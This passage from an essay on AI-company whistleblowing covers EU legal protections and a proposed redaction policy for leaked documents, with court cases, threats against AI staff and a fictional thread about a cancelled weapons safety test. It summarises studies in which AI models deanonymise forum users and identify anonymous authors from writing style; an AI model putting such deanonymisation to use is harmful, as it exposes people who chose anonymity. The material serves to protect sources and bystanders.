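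The amendment also made it a breach, from 2 December 2026, for companies to sell AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An employee who knew that an image generator lacked such safeguards could report this without handing over any user's conversations.

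The postponement did not affect the rules for frontier developers. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If an employee in Dublin reasonably believed that skipping a weapons test broke these rules, they could go directly to the AI Office and the Directive would protect them. They could not safely tell a third-party evaluator unless the company had chosen that evaluator to run its internal reporting channel. The Directive allows companies to hire an outside organisation for this, and a frontier developer would benefit from choosing one that understands the test results.

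### National security

The Directive does not affect national laws on classified information or member states' power to protect their security. The AI Act excludes systems made only for military or national-security purposes. An employee worried about a classified military model may therefore have no protection under either law.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no such blanket exclusion. A Romanian court convicted an employee of a military intelligence unit who had disclosed recordings of tapped telephone calls and alleged that the tapping was irregular. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated his right to free expression, but by then he had already been through a criminal trial. The Espionage Act gives American defendants no comparable chance to argue that the public needed to know.

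### Employees outside the EU

Most people who build frontier models work in the United States. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An engineer in San Francisco may know about a breach of EU law and can report it through the AI Office's tool. But protection from retaliation comes from the laws of EU member states, and the Directive's articles do not expressly extend it to staff who work outside the EU.

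American law would probably not help the engineer either. SB 53 and the federal trade-secret immunity do not cover reports to a regulator in Brussels, and California's general statute covers only breaches of American laws. If the engineer sent confidential test results to the AI Office, the company might be able to fire and sue them.

The tool's anonymity therefore matters much more to the engineer in San Francisco than to a colleague in Dublin who sends the same evidence. The EU could narrow this gap by forbidding developers that sell models in Europe from punishing employees anywhere in the world for reporting to the AI Office. It could fine a Californian company that broke this rule, though it could not force the company to give the engineer their job back.

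## What a redaction policy should contain, and the case against one

Redaction means removing names or other details from a document before sharing or publishing it. It can protect people the disclosure isn't about, but it can also mislead readers, and it sometimes fails. The EU's Whistleblower Directive limits what a source may disclose but leaves journalists to decide which names to print. A publisher who sets redaction rules in advance is less likely to change them to suit a story.

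### The case for removing names

When a company does something wrong, the public usually needs to know what it did and who decided to do it, but seldom needs the names of everyone in the message thread. In the earlier example of the skipped test, readers could judge the executive's decision without knowing who the project manager was.

Wrongly leaving out a name is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. A publisher can print the name later if it turns out to matter, but nobody can recall a name from the internet, as WikiLeaks' unredacted cables showed.

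Named people may also be in physical danger. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices after a reported threat. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. According to a federal complaint, he intended to kill Altman and was carrying a document that listed other AI executives (Fortune, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. Two days after the attack, two people allegedly shot at the house from a car, though it is unclear whether Altman was their target.

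Other staff have received threats too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) cites records showing that San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a fake name allegedly posted a threat against employees' children.

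No leak is known to have caused any of these incidents, and Altman's name was already public. But the incidents show what a few people are willing to do to someone they associate with AI. According to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are spending millions of dollars on security for their executives. A junior engineer named in a leaked email probably has no such protection. That is a good reason to leave out unnecessary names, but the risk to any one employee is still small, so it is a poor reason to withhold the documents.

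### What a court released about OpenAI

Judges often have to decide how much of a company's internal material the public may see. One judge had to do so in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission. In January 2026, thousands of pages of evidence became public, including parts of sworn pre-trial interviews with executives and former board members (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyers had obtained the evidence legally, so this was not a leak, but the judge faced many of the same questions as a newspaper with leaked material.

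Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated openness as the default. Her *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she refused most of the requests to seal papers about Musk's private life and let him redact one sentence.

Musk had also asked her to keep several private matters from the jury:

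- She barred questions about possible drug use, because OpenAI's side could point to no other evidence of it.
- She allowed evidence that he had attended the Burning Man festival in 2017, because it might show how much attention he was paying to negotiations with OpenAI at the time.
- She allowed evidence of his relationship with a former OpenAI board member, because it affected her credibility as a witness and her role as a go-between.
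- At Microsoft's request, she excluded an expert witness's family litigation, which had nothing to do with his expertise, and sealed part of his testimony.

Her reasoning about what a jury may hear also applies to what the public may read, though the two questions are different. A private fact should be disclosed only if it is well supported and is evidence about the matter in dispute.

The evidence also involved outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that court filings described Musk approaching Mark Zuckerberg about financing a takeover of OpenAI. Zuckerberg was not a party to the case, but his claim to privacy was weak because he runs a competitor and the approach was a business matter. Ordinary users have a much stronger claim. In a separate copyright case, a judge wanted details that could identify users removed from OpenAI's chat logs, but ordered the company to hand over the journal of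 its president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Protecting users more than a company's president seems right, although a journal is about as private as a document can be, and the judge ordered OpenAI to give it to the opposing lawyers, not to publish it.

Even a careful court exposes people for an uncertain benefit. The public pretrial documents in Musk v. Altman included private text messages, according to Fortune (2026). In one, Altman told Musk, "You're my hero." The jury then decided that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had deceived him, as PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* points out.

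### Can readers trust an edited document?

The most serious objection to redaction is that readers cannot check what was removed, and a cut can change a passage's meaning, as the Musk case shows. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI (2026) accused Musk's lawyers of cherry-picking from Brockman's notes, and printed longer passages with the quoted words marked. The lawyers had written that Musk insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk was asking how to turn the non-profit into something that was essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". Both are kinds of for-profit company, so the lawyers' quotation left out that Musk was asking about a for-profit structure.

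OpenAI's version was also incomplete, with an unexplained gap in the middle of one of its longer passages. Restoring the context did not always help OpenAI. The lawyers had quoted Brockman's worry that Musk could correctly say the founders weren't honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, and the full sentence adds that they wanted it "just without him".

A publisher who redacts can distort a document in the same way, although neither side was removing names to protect anyone. Publishers should therefore print whole messages wherever they can and mark every gap with its length and the reason for it. Courts already keep this kind of record. For example, the *JST Sealing Motions Standing Order* (2026), issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, requires lawyers to list their sealing requests in a table with a column for the ruling on each document.

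Readers would still have to trust the reasons in the log. An outsider with no stake in the story could compare the full document with the redacted version and say publicly whether the cuts changed its meaning. Gizmodo's committee of academics could have done this for the Facebook documents.

Readers also cannot necessarily verify a complete document by reading it. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts. They then asked the same model who had written them. For 45 per cent of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, the model attributed at least one imitation to the real author. The test did not show whether people would be fooled, but a convincing style is poor evidence that a leaked message is genuine. Confirmation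 from the company or a second source is much better.

### Hiding what is awkward

An editor can also use privacy as an excuse to remove something inconvenient. A newspaper might cut a message in which an executive mentions that an outside laboratory has already run the test, because it weakens the story. Companies over-redact too, sometimes for no obvious reason. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) found that X Corp., Musk's social media company, had redacted the publicly available web domains of SpaceX and Tesla from an affidavit by Musk.

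Courts deal with this by making whoever wants secrecy justify it. In federal courts in the western United States, lawyers need "compelling reasons" to seal papers that are more than tangentially related to the merits of a case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Seal*. A New York judge explained in *Lively v. Wayfarer Opinion re Sealing* (2026) that agreement between the two sides is not enough. The same should apply to leaks, because a newspaper and a company might both prefer to leave something out, for example to protect an executive who has been one of the paper's best sources.

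*Walters Unsealing Order* (Cason, 2025) unsealed the record in a Georgia lawsuit against OpenAI because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. Neither side had objected. This test is too harsh for the junior staff in a leaked document, who often don't know that anyone has it and so cannot object. It would be fairer to presume that what people did should be published and that the names of junior staff and outsiders should be withheld. An editor who departs from either presumption should have to explain why.

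### Names and responsibility

Some people object that nobody will answer for a wrong if the documents mention only "a manager". This objection has some merit, because a vague description lets the guilty manager deny involvement and leaves every other manager under suspicion.

A redaction policy should name the people who made the decision and give everyone else a label that stays the same throughout. *Opinion and Order* (2026) describes the use of such labels in a lawsuit over access to American government personnel records. The government could replace the names of people affiliated with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, with labels such as "OPM-1", but it had to give the other side a confidential list of the real names. Readers of the public version could follow one person from page to page, and the lawyers could still find out who had done what.

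Labels can also protect the wrong people. Someone with a modest title may have had a great deal of power, so the editor should consider what each person could decide as well as their rank. Junior employees should not always be anonymous either. If an engineer falsified a safety result on their own initiative, and the evidence is strong, the public may have good reason to know who it was. That is very different from naming people for where they once worked, as the list of former OpenAI staff did.

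Other critics think privacy matters too little to restrict leaks at all. One online author who wants more leaks from AI companies listed possible reasons not to fund a guide for whistleblowers, and marked one of them, the exposure of employees' private lives, "Disagree". The author thinks clear evidence from a single insider might convince more people than hundreds of speculative arguments. If AI threatens everyone, embarrassing a few employees does seem a minor harm by comparison.

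But this is an argument for publishing evidence, and a colleague's divorce or illness is rarely evidence of danger from AI. Printing such details might even distract readers from the danger. The author also wants the public to see redacted original documents, not only journalists' accounts of them, so the practical disagreement may be small.

### When redaction fails

Covering a name does not always hide the person, because readers may still be able to combine the remaining details to work out who it is, which is known as jigsaw identification. For example, an editor might cover an engineer's name in a message leaked from a company with 3,000 employees but leave in her team, start date and role.

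| Detail left in the message | Employees who still fit |
|---|---|
| She works at the company | 3,000 |
| She is on the evaluation team | 60 |
| She joined in spring 2025 | 12 |
| She designs tests | 3 |

None of these details identifies her by itself, but together they fit only three people. One more detail, such as a meeting she missed, might identify her. Colleagues may also blame the other two for something they never wrote. If a quarter of the evaluation team design tests, removing the start date would leave 15 people instead of three.

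An editor should count the people who fit all the details at once, because multiplying the separate proportions can give the wrong number. For example, if the company hired most of its test designers in spring 2025, more than three people would fit.

Even before AI agents, a few details could identify someone who was not named. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that a postal code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. AI has made this kind of search much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each had written. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and got 25 wrong, for $1 to $4 per user. These users were easier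 to find than most because they had never tried to hide.

Another of their experiments used text closer to a leaked document. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they used AI. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, though the researchers could not be certain of these matches. It also made two wrong matches. The scientists' descriptions of their own work helped identify them, and an engineer arguing about a test in a leaked message would also describe her work.

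Models can sometimes identify an author from the text alone. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Who wrote each review had never been made public. Without searching the web, the model named the right person for 55 per cent of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, this rose to 76 per cent when the model also had a public list of 3,672 reviewers. At most 84 per cent of the sample had authors on that list, so the model identified about nine in ten of those it could have. A staff list might similarly help a model identify who wrote a leaked document.

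Most employees are probably harder to recognise than these reviewers. The model identified no reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, so a safety researcher who has published dozens of essays is at much greater risk of being identified than an engineer who has never written in public. The model also worked out who wrote 43 per cent of stories over 4,000 words but only 14 per cent of those under 500, and workplace messages are usually short.

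If an editor can't guess who wrote a redacted message, that is little evidence that an AI model can't. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers asked to pick the author of an anonymous paper from a group of likely candidates were right 11 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for AI models. If the exact wording is not part of the evidence, a summary is safer than a quotation. But Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the risk without eliminating it, so an editor should never promise anyone that redaction will keep them anonymous.

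This is a reason to publish less, but not to give up on redaction, because a name that an expert could work out with effort is still better protected than one that appears in a headline.

### A model policy

The policy below is for anyone who publishes leaked material from an AI company. A regulator can usually receive more.

| What the document contains | Normal rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers | Name them if they made, approved or hid the decision | Omit them if they had no part in it |
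| Junior staff | Use a consistent label, and a vaguer job title if the real one would identify them | Name someone who did serious wrong on their own initiative, if the evidence is strong |
| Accused persons | Get their reply before naming them, and print it beside the accusation | Publish without a reply if they refuse to give one or the danger is too urgent to wait |
| Third parties, such as users | Remove names and identifying details | They agree, or they are powerful people whose own conduct is at issue |
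| Private life | Remove it, even for executives | It is well-supported evidence of the wrong |
| Hazardous technical detail | Describe the result, and remove instructions, working prompts and unfixed weaknesses | None for publication; a regulator with the right expertise may need the full text |
| Details that identify the source | Remove them, and discuss doubtful ones with the source | The source has chosen to be named and understands the risk |

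Journalists' codes support much of this. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American group, says private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves. The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, allows exceptions to its privacy rules in the public interest, but editors must show they reasonably believed publication would serve that interest. Neither code was written for weapons tests, so the rule on hazardous detail needs outside expertise.

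An editor who did not obtain the document should make the final decision on redactions, with advice from a lawyer and, for technical passages, from an expert who does not work for the company or a competitor. The source should not decide alone, because they have a stake in the story, and neither should the company. The company may ask for redactions, as Meta did with Harvard's archive, but the editor should be free to refuse. I would require two editors to agree before printing a private person's name.

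Some material should not go to a publisher. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests narrowly scoped, non-public whistleblower programmes to help governments check whether others are complying with an AI agreement. Such a programme would suit evidence that consists mostly of hazardous information.

A redaction policy should give the accused a right to reply. They should see the messages they appear in, not a vague summary, and have reasonable time to answer. Under EU law, people accused in a report to an authority already have the right to be heard. A junior employee whose name has been replaced with a label should be able to reply under that label and stay anonymous. The company should release them from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from answering, and the article should say so if the company refuses.

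**The unredacted copy.** The publisher should keep one complete copy and store the list linking labels to names separately. The deciding editors need the complete copy to correct mistakes, and the outside reader needs it to check the edits. A regulator or court might also ask for it, so the publisher should get legal advice on what can be shared without exposing the source. Hazardous pages are safer with the regulator than in a newsroom. The publisher should set a date to review whether it still needs the rest, subject to any legal duty to preserve it.

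**Corrections.** Newspapers normally correct mistakes prominently, but repeating an exposed name in a correction would spread it further. If an editor prints a name that should have stayed private, they should remove it immediately, tell the person, and ask other outlets to remove it too. The public correction should say only that the article identified someone it should not have. Someone the article falsely accused may want the correction to name them, and that should be their choice. If the editor redacted too much, they should restore the passage and record the date in the log.

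### A message thread, line by line

The fictional thread below adds detail to the earlier example of the skipped weapons test. The developer has 3,000 employees, and someone has given a newspaper the messages cancelling the test.

| Message | What the editor publishes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth Calder, chief product officer, orders Tom Birch to cancel the test so that the model can launch on Monday | The full message, with Calder's name; Birch becomes "Project Manager A" | Calder made the decision, and Birch only received it |
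| 2. Birch confirms the change and asks whether the safety board knows | The full message, under his label | It proves that somebody raised the question, and his name adds nothing |
| 3. Calder replies that the board can hear about it after the launch | The full message | It shows who chose to keep the board uninformed |
| 4. Lena Ortiz objects, and pastes in a test question with the previous model's dangerous answer | The objection, from "Engineer B", with a note that the editor removed a test question and answer | The warning is evidence, but the answer could help someone make a weapon |
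| 5. Ortiz adds that she has designed tests since joining the evaluation team in spring 2025 | A note that the editor removed career details | Only three employees fit the description |
| 6. Birch says he will miss a call because his son is in hospital | A note that the editor removed a private message | A child's health has nothing to do with the test |
| 7. A sales manager pastes in a customer's conversation, with her name, to show demand for the new model | The sales manager's argument, under a label, without the conversation | The customer never agreed to appear |
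| 8. Omar Lind, head of safety, writes "Fine with me" | Nothing until Lind has had a chance to reply | He may have been agreeing to something else |
| 9. Calder jokes about a board member's divorce | A note that the editor removed a private remark | It is embarrassing, but it is not evidence about the test |
| 10. In a message that only Ortiz received, Birch says he thinks Calder is wrong | Nothing, not even a note | The company would conclude that one of the two was the source |

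A judge would be familiar with the kind of removal made in message 6, because many courts in the western United States accept medical privacy as a compelling reason to seal a record, according to *Preston House v. TH Foods, Inc* (2025).

Editors should mark every gap except the one left by message 10, where even a note might show the company which conversation the newspaper had. The log should say that the editor may have left out some messages entirely to protect a source. An editor might abuse this exception, so the outside reader should see those messages too and confirm that leaving them out does not change the story.

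The decision on message 5 also has a drawback, because readers will take Engineer B's objection more seriously if they know that she designs such tests. The editor could call her "an employee with experience of safety testing", but only after checking that the description fits many people.

Lind's message shows why the reply matters. If he explains that he was agreeing to a new time for the afternoon call, and a calendar invitation sent a minute earlier supports him, the editor should leave his message out. If he had approved the cancellation, the public would have good reason to know, since safety was his job. If he doesn't answer and there is no other evidence, three ambiguous words are too little to justify accusing him.

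Calder should also see messages 1 and 3 before publication. She might answer that an outside laboratory had already run an equivalent test. The editor should ask her for the laboratory's report, have an expert check it, and print her answer beside the order even if she cannot produce the report.
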